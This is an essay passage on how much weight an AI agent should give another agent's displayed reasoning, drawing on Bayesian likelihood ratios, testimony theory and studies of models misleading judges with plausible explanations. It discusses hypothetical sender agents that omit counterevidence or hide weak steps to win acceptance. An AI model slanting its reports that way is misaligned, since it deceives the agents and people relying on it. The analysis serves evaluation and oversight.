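# Should an AI agent treat another agent's displayed reasoning as evidence or as rhetoric?

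## What displayed reasoning is and how to measure whether it helps

Displayed reasoning is any text that an AI system shows a reader as the reasons for an answer. The reader, who may be a person or another AI system, has to decide how much weight to give the text.

Suppose a software company runs several AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own. One agent has spent six hours looking for the cause of a fault in the payment system. It reports that two processes sometimes write to the same record at once, and it attaches a page of reasoning. A second agent must decide whether to rewrite that part of the code. It could repeat the search, but that would take another six hours and defeat the purpose of dividing the work. So it reads the page, which is clear and competent and has no obvious errors. The agent that wrote the page is the sender, and the agent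 that must decide what to believe is the receiver. How much should reading the page raise the receiver's confidence in the diagnosis?

### Traces, summaries and explanations

The answer depends partly on what kind of text the displayed reasoning is. Many language models write intermediate text before they give a final answer. In it, they restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and drop what fails. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Its main purpose is to improve the answer, which doesn't guarantee that anyone else can learn from it.

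Some companies show the trace. *Thinking Mode*, a guide for programmers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says its models return the chain of thought in a field beside the answer. The large American developers mostly show a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a similar guide for its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the programmer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* says the system outputs only the summary. A summary can leave out a doubt or a wrong turn that was in the trace. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but readers can't check this without seeing the trace.

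A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer exists. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 answer exam problems and then had DeepSeek V3 argue for each answer, including the wrong ones. V3 had no part in reaching the answers, so its text could not be a record of how R1 reached them. An agent that asks another agent to explain a finished answer will usually get this kind of text. Displayed reasoning also varies in layout. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it, which might be a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of subproblems.

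Ordinary users mostly see summaries of a model's reasoning, if they look at all. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said that only a very small share of people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Models that grade other models may read displayed reasoning more thoroughly than users do. Developers use them to score answers during training and testing, and those answers often come with a trace or a post-hoc explanation.

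What agents in a team can read depends on how the system passes information between them. OpenAI lets models of the same family reuse one another's stored reasoning, in a form that the programmer cannot read. When the work passes to a model from another family, the system drops that reasoning, and the new agent has only the visible messages. So in the payment case, the page might be a trace, a summary of a trace, or something the sender wrote for the receiver to read, and the receiver may not know which.

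### Testimony, argument and rhetoric

Suppose the page states that the sender reproduced the fault 14 times in 200 runs. The receiver did not watch those runs, so if it believes the figure, it does so on the sender's word. This makes the statement testimony. Philosophers use the word broadly, and in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* it covers any case in which one person tells something to another. They have long disagreed about what entitles a hearer to believe testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts those who require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable with those who think the hearer has a right to believe the speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

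The page also includes an argument that a second process can get in between the program's release of its lock on line 212 and its write to the record on line 215. An argument offers premises and steps so that the receiver can see for itself that the conclusion follows. Here, the receiver can open the file and check those lines. If they match the sender's description, that step no longer depends on the sender's honesty.

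Rhetoric is text chosen for its effect on the receiver's belief, whether or not the conclusion is true. An assured tone can be rhetoric, and so can an omission, even if every sentence in the text is true. Suppose the fault appeared in two further runs with only one process running, which counts against the diagnosis, and the sender left those runs out because they would weaken its case.

A single sentence can do all of this. If the sender writes that the early release of the lock "explains all 14 failures", it offers an inference, asks the receiver to trust its count, and omits the two awkward runs. The receiver's belief can be mixed too, since actual beliefs may have more than one basis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Sorting texts into evidence and rhetoric therefore does little to help the receiver, who needs to know how much weight to give the displayed reasoning and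 on what grounds.

### Acceptance rates and the likelihood ratio

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures the weight of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the sender would have produced an equally good page of reasoning for a wrong diagnosis, the ratio is 1, and the page should not change the receiver's confidence, however well it reads.

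Nobody can read that ratio off the page. Experimenters can, however, observe what receivers do. They take a set of answers whose correctness they know, show them to a receiver, and count. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the receiver accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, its false acceptance rate. Now consider someone who learns only that the receiver accepted an answer, such as the engineer at the software company who sees the second agent begin its rewrite. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's odds should change like this:

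$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The likelihood ratio for an acceptance is therefore *a*/*b*. If the receiver accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the ratio is 1 and the engineer learns nothing from an acceptance. The ratio for a rejection is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), where a lower value is more informative.

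To find out whether the reasoning helps, the experimenter measures *a* and *b* twice on the same answers, once with the reasoning and once without it. Suppose that without the reasoning, a receiver accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows two possible results of showing the receiver the reasoning.

| | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Answers accepted, if half are right | Accuracy, if half are right | Accuracy, if 94% are right |
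|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning shown | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 45% | 65% | 60.6% |
| Reasoning raises both rates | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 65% | 65% | 78.2% |
| Reasoning raises only *a* | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 55% | 75% | 79.4% |

When both rates rise by 20 points, the receiver trusts more and discriminates about as well as before. An acceptance is now weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the ratio has dropped from 2.0 to 1.6. A rejection is somewhat stronger evidence that an answer is wrong (its ratio goes from 0.57 to 0.40), as expected when the receiver rejects less readily. When only *a* rises, acceptances and rejections both become more informative, because something in the displayed reasoning has helped the receiver tell right answers from wrong ones.

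*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates willingness to accept from ability to discriminate, using two measures from signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying yes-or-no judgments. Discriminability is *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means a more lenient receiver. In the invented example, the rise in both rates moves *d′* only from 0.78 to 0.84, while *c* falls from 0.14 to −0.42. The same rise in *a* alone takes *d′* to 1.37.

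The ratio should always appear with *a* and *b*, because a receiver that accepts 2% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 4 and is nearly useless. The value of *b* depends on the wrong answers as well as the receiver, since some are much easier to spot than others. With no explanation in view, the graders that Cai and colleagues tested accepted on average about 58% of the wrong answers in the main set, but only 16% of those planted on easy questions. The papers also define "false alarm" differently. Cai and colleagues use it for accepting a wrong answer, while Lim and colleagues use it for reporting an error in a correct trace.

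### Why agreement, stated trust and accuracy mislead

Many studies and product teams use simpler measures, the most obvious being how often the receiver agrees with the sender. In the table, agreement is highest, at 65%, in the case where the reasoning barely improved the receiver's discrimination, so a sender that wanted to look useful by this measure would aim for that case.

Trust ratings are also a doubtful measure of sound judgment. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in the reasoning mainly followed their agreement with the model's verdict, even where the reasoning contained flaws. Helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the post-hoc explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them. Preferences can mislead too. In the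 study by Lim and colleagues, participants located planted errors much less often in the format that drew the most votes as overall favourite (26%) than in a plain sequence of steps.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that the receiver judges correctly, depends on both *a* and *b*, weighted by how many of the answers are right. When 94% are right, accuracy (the table's last column) rises from 60.6% to 78.2% if the reasoning raises both rates, and to 79.4% if it raises only *a*. An experimenter who saw only those figures would conclude that the two kinds of reasoning were about equally good. A receiver that accepted everything without reading would score higher than both, at 94%, even though its likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

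The 94% is roughly the share of correct answers in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), where models judged answers to GSM8K, a set of fairly simple mathematics problems. Weak judges accepted more answers once they saw the reasoning, in some cases nearly all of them, which made their verdicts appear more accurate. Accuracy can also stay about the same when the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers change. When the graders tested by Cai and colleagues saw plausible explanations, their average accuracy fell by less than two points, but their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by more than twelve.

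Palod and colleagues dealt with the problem by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With a balanced set this equals *b*/(*a* + *b*), so it carries the same information as the likelihood ratio. In the row where both rates rise, false trust is 38% if half the answers are right and under 4% if 94% are, although the receiver behaves the same way in both cases. Applying *a* and *b* from a balanced set to a system that is nearly always right requires assuming that receivers keep the same threshold when errors are rare, but they may well relax it.

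These rates measure whether a receiver has used the reasoning well. They don't settle what the receiver in the payment case should rely on when it reads the page, and there are five main views on that. The first is that it should judge the argument itself, checking the premises and steps and ignoring who sent them. The second is that it should treat the page as testimony and weigh it by the sender's reliability and motives. The third is that it should discount the page as advocacy, selected to win acceptance. Others hold that a trace is a record of how the model produced its answer, and so is only as good as its faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects what actually produced that answer. The fifth view is that the receiver should trust the reasoning only when an opponent with the means and motive to attack it has had the chance to reply.

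## The view that the argument should be judged on its merits

Once the second agent has confirmed the sender's point about the lock, it shouldn't matter whether the page came from the company's best engineer or from a program with a poor record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes the general case for this view in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He accepts that a speaker's expertise is evidence, but argues that it adds very little once a listener has the whole argument.

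### Why a full argument makes the speaker matter less

In the essay's first scenario, a famous geologist named Barry makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener named Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising claim, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. In the second scenario, David supports a surprising claim about physics with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur thinks the claim 90% likely. Ernie's argument for an equally surprising claim involves several leaps of faith, and Arthur thinks that claim 10% likely. David and Ernie each say they could not give anyone a better explanation.

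Authority and argument begin to differ when Arthur gets the missing information in each scenario. Barry and Charles write out full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have roughly the same credentials. Yudkowsky says that if Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles, while David still has a great advantage over Ernie. Hearing the arguments removed most of the effect of authority, but learning the credentials barely changed the effect of the arguments.

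Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The pavement becomes slippery one minute after the sprinkler starts and stays slippery until just after it stops, so if the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90%. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the probability at 9%. Someone who knows both facts should say 90%, exactly as if they knew only about the sprinkler. Night matters because it makes a running sprinkler more likely, and a person who can already see the sprinkler running learns nothing more from the dark. In the language of probability theory, the sprinkler *screens off* the night:

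$$P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{night, sprinkler})=P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{sprinkler})$$

This follows from how the causes are arranged, not from the 90% and the 9% alone, and other arrangements give different results. When someone rolls two dice, seeing the first doesn't help an onlooker predict the second. But if the onlooker learns that the total is 7, seeing the first die is enough to work out the second. If the first shows 6, the second must show 1.

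For argument and authority, Yudkowsky draws a chain like the sprinkler's:

$$\text{truth}\rightarrow\text{goodness of the argument}\rightarrow\text{expert belief}$$

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come across those arguments and change their minds. When Arthur hears only Barry's assertion, he reasons backwards along the chain, from the belief to a good argument he hasn't seen, and from there to the truth of the claim. Once he has the argument itself, the last link is of no use to him:

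$$P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument, expert})=P(\text{truth}\mid\text{argument})$$

In this chain only the argument affects what the expert believes, so given the argument, the expert is just as likely to believe the claim if it is false as if it is true. The expert's belief therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives Arthur no further evidence. This no longer holds if the truth can affect the expert's belief by a route that bypasses the argument Arthur has read.

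### The competence and completeness conditions

Yudkowsky therefore attaches two conditions. Arthur must know enough to understand the technical arguments, since "otherwise they're just impressive noises". The argument must also include every inferential step the speaker took and all the support the speaker relied on, including any authorities the speaker had listened to.

He also admits that in practice nobody can get rid of authority altogether. One reason is that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't make up for this by hearing the evidence the authority did consider. As an invented example, suppose the page on the payment fault leaves the receiver with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the diagnosis. Suppose also that if the diagnosis is wrong, a record somewhere in the logs refutes it, and that any honest sender who found the record would withdraw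 the page. A sender with long experience of the system would find it 80% of the time, and a newcomer 20%. The sender's continued support for the diagnosis therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5 for the experienced sender and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the newcomer. The odds become 15 to 1 (94%) with the experienced sender and 3.75 to 1 (79%) with the newcomer, although both wrote the same page.

Experience can also matter to an argument's steps. Yudkowsky notes that judging the strength of an inference may take intuitions that come only with thirty years in a field. All else being equal, he thinks a statement about Bayesian probability deserves slightly more belief when it comes from E. T. Jaynes, an eminent authority on the subject, than when it comes from himself. But he writes that "algebra trumps authority" in the case of a minor error he had found in one of Jaynes's books.

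The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that few cases come near these conditions. He wrote that people can find full arguments, presented to an audience able to understand them, in only a few technical areas, and that even when people seem to offer such arguments, they often present a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky replied that this was "surely true", but he still thought that people tend to give authority too much credence where they could partly evaluate the arguments. He added that experts follow the herd and errors in mathematics go unnoticed, so it is wiser as a general habit to rely more on argument wherever possible. But he also said that nobody should believe a non-expert's plausible talk over mathematics they can't follow. He made another exception for global warming, where so many observations bear on the question that a layperson who tried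 to check the evidence would do even worse than one who tried to choose an authority.

Hanson's point seems right, and the reply to it is a substantial concession. The equation is a theorem about a particular chain of causes, but the advice to lean on argument is a rule of thumb, and whether it is a good one depends on which mistake a given receiver makes more often. Neither man offered data on that. Seventeen years later, another commenter on the essay argued that much of the public now errs in the other direction. In their experience, audiences for popular cranks wrongly believe they know enough to follow the technical arguments. That is one person's impression, but it illustrates a real difficulty with the competence condition, which is that a receiver who fails it may be unable to tell.

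Displayed reasoning often fails the completeness condition too. A summary omits things by design, and even a full trace is complete only if it contains whatever led the model to its answer.

### What an argument can add for someone who has the premises

The agent deciding whether to rewrite the payment code already had lines 212 and 215. If an argument only states what follows from facts the receiver already has, it isn't obvious how the argument could be evidence of anything.

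Another agent's displayed reasoning wouldn't be evidence to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Under the rules of probability, a conclusion can't be less probable than the premises that entail it, so anyone certain of the premises must already be certain of everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this property *logical omniscience*. A reasoner with this property would know every theorem of arithmetic as soon as it accepted the axioms, so a proof would never change its beliefs.

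Real reasoners have to work things out. Anyone who can multiply has all the premises needed to determine whether 8,633 is prime, but most people couldn't say whether it is. Trial division takes up to 24 divisions, one for each prime below the number's square root. If somebody writes "89 × 97", the reader can confirm with a single multiplication that 8,633 isn't prime. The message contains no new fact about the world, but it saves the reader nearly all of the search, whoever wrote it. Similarly, the note about lines 212 and 215 shows the second agent where to look in a large body of code that it could have read for itself.

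In the 1990s, the philosopher Kevin Korb and his Monash University colleagues McConachy and Zukerman built a program that treats an audience as a reasoner of this limited kind. Their paper *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation* describes the program, called the Nice Argument Generator (NAG), where a "nice" argument is both persuasive and correct. NAG holds two networks of beliefs with probabilities attached, a normative model for judging whether an argument is correct and a user model for estimating its effect on the audience. Another of their papers, *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis*, explains that the program simulates attention in both models and updates only the parts in focus. An audience modelled this way can hold every premise and still miss the conclusion if the relevant beliefs never come into focus together.

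This also makes the order of an argument important. McConachy, Korb and Zukerman observe in *Deciding What Not to Say* that believed premises and the inferences connecting them may fail to persuade if they are badly ordered. Order would not matter to a logically omniscient reader, but arrangement and emphasis help everyone else follow a sound argument. They are also tools of rhetoric. NAG guards against rhetoric by presenting an argument only when it succeeds in both models, whereas a sender that consulted only the user model would be producing rhetoric.

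Korb later applied Bayesian principles to everyday arguments in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (Korb, 2004), and found more merit in the traditional fallacies than most people do. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reached a similar view in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006). They point out that it can be good reasoning to infer that a drug isn't toxic because tests found no toxic effects, even though this argument has the same form as a textbook bad one, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. How good the drug argument is depends on how likely the tests were to detect toxicity, how often they give false alarms, and how probable toxicity was beforehand.

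Suppose a drug has an even chance of being toxic and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test detects 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If it detects only 10%, the probability rises to 53%. The argument in both cases is "the test found nothing, so the drug is safe". A receiver that judged the two arguments by their form would rate them equally, so judging an argument on its merits takes knowledge of the subject as well as logic. Two competent receivers can also read the same argument and end with different beliefs because they started with different ones.

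### Proofs that a program can check

The view is strongest where a program can check every step of an argument. This happened in 2026 with the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns bounded linear operators on a Hilbert space, which here is an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. Such an operator moves the points of the space linearly, without stretching anything beyond a fixed factor. The problem asks whether every such operator must map some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

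In 2023 the mathematician Per Enflo posted a 13-page preprint arguing that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is yes. Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, remarked that experts usually reject attempts at famous problems quickly, but treated this one differently because of its author. Enflo was well qualified, having published a counterexample in 1987 for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Someone who had to go by reputation would have leaned towards yes.

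On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an internal Claude model's proof that the answer is no. The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace. It came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, called a kernel, can check each step against the rules of logic.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows how a receiver can check such a proof without trusting the sender. The auditors took the source files, wrote their own build configuration and ran none of the scripts Anthropic supplied. Three kernels, each written in a different programming language, accepted the proof. The auditors traced the 55,855 definitions and results it draws on and found that it rests on three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. They also tried to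 make the check fail. Lean rejected the result when they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and one of the kernels rejected the proof when they withheld a necessary axiom from it.

Enflo's standing and Anthropic's interest in a success now have no bearing on the question. *Go Check Yourself* concludes that the 2023 claim is wrong unless there is a fault in Lean's kernels and logic or in its library of definitions. Both of Yudkowsky's conditions hold here, because the kernel can follow every step and a proof with a step missing doesn't pass. Completeness is also easier to achieve than in the payment case, because a valid proof from accepted axioms leaves no room for counterevidence that only an expert would know.

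Some developers already use this to let AI agents build on one another's work. One project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, has Lean's kernel re-check every contribution, so that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library".

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The auditors first checked whether Claude's theorem was about Hilbert spaces or only about Banach spaces, for which counterexamples had existed since the 1980s. A proof of the Banach version would also have passed the kernels, but the result would not have been new. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), a post on a forum for Lean users, announced a full formalisation, with no "sorry", of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function. The first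 reply pointed to a line that a comment in the code labelled a stub, or placeholder, of the zeta function. A proof about a placeholder can be correct at every step and still show nothing about the zeta function.

This check takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem. It is easier still if the statement comes from a third party. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a page in a public collection of formally stated conjectures, provides such a statement for this problem. A receiver who agrees to a statement like that in advance can leave checking the proof to the kernel.

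### When the receiver can check only some of the steps

Most of the reasoning that agents show one another isn't written in Lean, and checking informal reasoning is slow. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and, according to Anthropic, took months to verify. A receiver with less time will check some steps and accept the rest unchecked. The commenter who worried about cranks noted that a single flaw can make an entire argument wrong, and that a partial evaluation may not find it.

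The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose the argument is a chain in which every step must hold, and that arguments for right answers have no flaws while each argument for a wrong answer has exactly one, equally likely to be at any step. The receiver checks a share *s* of the steps and notices a flaw in a checked step with probability *d*. An argument for a right answer always passes, and one for a wrong answer passes with probability 1 − *sd*, so the likelihood ratio from finding no flaw is 1/(1 − *sd*).

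| Share of steps checked | Chance of noticing a flaw in a checked step | Likelihood ratio of a clean check | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 90% | 80% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 90% | 100% | 10.0 | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | no limit | 100% |

A kernel belongs in the last row. A careful reader who checks 90% of the steps, would catch 80% of any flaws in them, and finds none should be 78% confident that the argument is sound. That is probably less confident than the reader would feel after so much work.

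Even 78% is too high, because flaws aren't spread evenly. They tend to occur in the difficult steps, which a hurried receiver skips, and a sender who wanted to win would deliberately put the weak step there. If half of all flaws lie in the tenth of the argument that the receiver didn't check, the chance of catching a flaw falls to 40%, the ratio to 1.7 and the confidence to about 63%.

An argument holds up better when its parts don't form a chain. If ten independent observations each support a diagnosis, a mistake in one doesn't affect the other nine, and a receiver who checks three at random learns something about the quality of the rest. The difficulty then is the one Yudkowsky saw with global warming, where a layperson can't survey enough of the evidence to know which conclusion it supports overall.

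Other premises, such as the sender's count of 14 failures in 200 runs, can't be checked by reading. The second agent has to accept the count as testimony unless it repeats the runs.

At that point the sender's reliability limits what even an excellent argument can do. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) consider a source that the listener thinks is 60% likely to be reliable. Starting from even odds, they strengthen the reported evidence up to a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion, and the listener's belief levels off short of certainty. If a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one is equally likely to report either way, the source reports in favour of a true claim with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and in favour of a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio of the report therefore can't exceed 4, and a listener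 who starts from even odds can't become more than 80% confident.

Hahn and colleagues also asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convincing short arguments should be. In one, a speaker argued that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The researchers varied the number of experiments (one or fifty) and where the speaker had read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee.com"). The students rated the argument as more convincing with fifty experiments than with one, and the number made more difference when the source was reliable. The source had a larger effect than the number of experiments, partly because the researchers chose two sources that differed so greatly in reliability. The students were right to consider the source, since they couldn't examine the experiments themselves.

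## The view that displayed reasoning is testimony from a source

When the second agent reads that the fault appeared 14 times in 200 runs, it is in the same position as those students. According to the testimony view, receivers depend on the sender in this way for much more of a page than they notice, so they should first consider who wrote it and how often that source has been right.

### Why a hearer may believe a speaker

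The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people may believe witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to perception, memory and inference. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the inference, the speaker or people like her have generally been reliable on such matters, so she is probably reliable now, and therefore what she says is probably true. A reductionist would let the second agent accept the count only if it had evidence that this sender or similar agents had been reliable.

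Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that children are right to trust others before they have any such evidence. Anti-reductionists agree, and hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a particular reason for doubt. On this view, the second agent could accept the count at once, as a driver accepts directions from a stranger.

Trusting testimony by default has a lot of support when the speakers are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most testimony is true, that liars risk their reputations, that upbringing teaches honesty, and that speakers seldom gain anything by deceiving a stranger. Little of this applies to a language model without further argument. A model can invent a figure with no motive to deceive, and it has no job or friends to lose when somebody finds out. Hearers' habit of rejecting implausible statements is also a poor defence against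 a source that is very good at sounding plausible. Trusting AI agents by default would need its own evidence, which a reductionist would recommend collecting anyway.

The philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend a third position, the assurance view, in which a hearer has reason to believe a speaker because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Moran compares this to making a promise. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads Moran as saying that the speaker's assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe, but that whether it is a good reason depends on her sincerity and on how responsibly she formed the belief. Schmitt objects that promises work differently, because a careless promise still binds the person who made it, while a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe it.

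Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, accepts that it can be reasonable to trust a speaker with a history of error if she is now careful and alert to what the hearer needs to know. But he denies that the hearer's trust is itself evidence. Trusting someone may make her more reliable, just as repairing a clock makes it more reliable, but the repair isn't evidence of what time it is.

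On the assurance view, a report written for a second agent might give that agent a reason for belief that a raw reasoning trace could not, even though a report is easier to slant. A model writes its raw trace on the way to an answer and addresses it to nobody. A reader may learn a great deal from the trace, as from someone's working notes, but nobody has vouched for its contents. A report is at least the kind of text that could carry an assurance.

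### Whether an AI system can testify

All this assumes that someone vouches for the text. Many philosophers deny that an AI system can do so. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the denial: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust rather than merely rely on.

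Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has had no fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) fails the first requirement. One fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but still can't be sanctioned. Sparrow et al. (2025) also start from responsibility in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that if nobody can hold machines to account for their claims, their output falls short of testimony. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models have no internal mechanism for forming or revising beliefs, so plausibility takes the place of justification.

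TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes the case most bluntly, though the essay is mainly about what people owe one another when they publish. TsviBT argues that readers want access to the thinking behind the words. They want to ask follow-up questions, trace a claim to whoever first made it, and track how often its author is right. In TsviBT's view, text from a language model offers none of this, and a person who posts it has staked nothing on it.

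Several commenters disagreed. One thought that interacting with the models contradicted the claim that no thought process lies behind their words. Another pointed to GPT-5, which had laid out its work on a scientific task, including its code and its corrections of its own mistakes. TsviBT replied that this sort of investigation does not produce new and interesting concepts. But the second agent needs a correct diagnosis rather than a new concept.

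The most useful comment imagines two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam war veterans. If a language model turned out to have written both, the number would still disprove the conjecture, but the interviews would be worthless as evidence. Displayed reasoning usually mixes claims a reader can check with claims that rely on trust in the source. A reader can check the note about lines 212 and 215 but has to trust the agent for the count of 14 failures. Unlike the interviews, though, those test runs may really have happened if the agent had access to the test system.

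Some philosophers have looked for an intermediate category. *Chatting with Bots* proposes that chatbots make "proto-assertions". Freiman and a co-author introduced the term "quasi-testimony" in 2021 without developing it, and Freiman now prefers "AI-testimony". By this he means a true proposition that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that a human hearer receives much as they would another person's word. He holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for its truth. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat AI output about facts and reasoning as testimony, and stop doing so only when a model describes its own inner states.

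Courts have also begun to hold someone responsible for what chatbots say. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for what the chatbot on its website had told consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling fits Butlin and Viebahn's point that AI systems can generate assertions on behalf of people. It is little help to the second agent, though, because one company runs both agents and could only sue itself.

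Whether displayed reasoning counts as testimony matters less to the agent receiving it than the size of this literature suggests. People rely on thermometers, which assert nothing, because their readings have generally been right. Likewise, if the sender's reports have usually been right, the next one is evidence. But if AI systems can't testify, the receiver loses the support that default trust and assurance get from a speaker whom others can blame, and it has to find another way to judge how reliable the sender is.

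### Arguing well as a sign of expertise

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree. Even a novice can find out things about a speaker, so Goldman thinks a layperson's trust in an expert needn't be blind, although some philosophers had described it that way. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The second agent can similarly check the logs to see whether the sender ever started 200 runs.

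Goldman lists five sources of evidence for the novice: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The arguments are the most relevant to displayed reasoning. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the experts answer each other. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence from her opponent, and the opponent never rebuts hers, the novice may reasonably infer that she knows more about the subject and is therefore more likely to be right. Quick, smooth replies also suggest expertise, but Goldman calls these signs "far more tenuous", since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without the knowledge.

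The strength of this inference depends on how often people without expertise can perform just as well. Suppose 90% of people who know a field can answer every objection promptly, and so can 30% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, and a novice who started from even odds should become 75% confident that the speaker knows the field. Now suppose the speakers are language models, and 98% of the competent ones and 95% of the incompetent ones can answer every objection promptly. The ratio falls to 1.03 and the novice's confidence to 51%.

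Those figures are invented, but something like the second case is easy to produce. Palod and colleagues did so when they had DeepSeek V3 argue for wrong answers as well as right ones. Counting rebuttals and ignoring polish doesn't help much either, because Goldman's novice can see that the expert has offered a rebuttal but can't judge whether it is sound, and a language model can nearly always offer one.

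A source's general expertise also doesn't establish that a particular claim is true. A model may deserve its reputation as a programmer and still be wrong about the payment fault, and its displayed reasoning might read much the same either way. People tend to give more warning that they may be wrong. TsviBT remarks that people with no special reason to look knowledgeable will generally admit when they don't know the answer to a mildly specialised question, whereas language models, at least on reproductive biology, routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries.

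A novice may learn more from a source's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who can't follow the pharmacology can still find out who sponsored a report.

### Whether argument can do without trust

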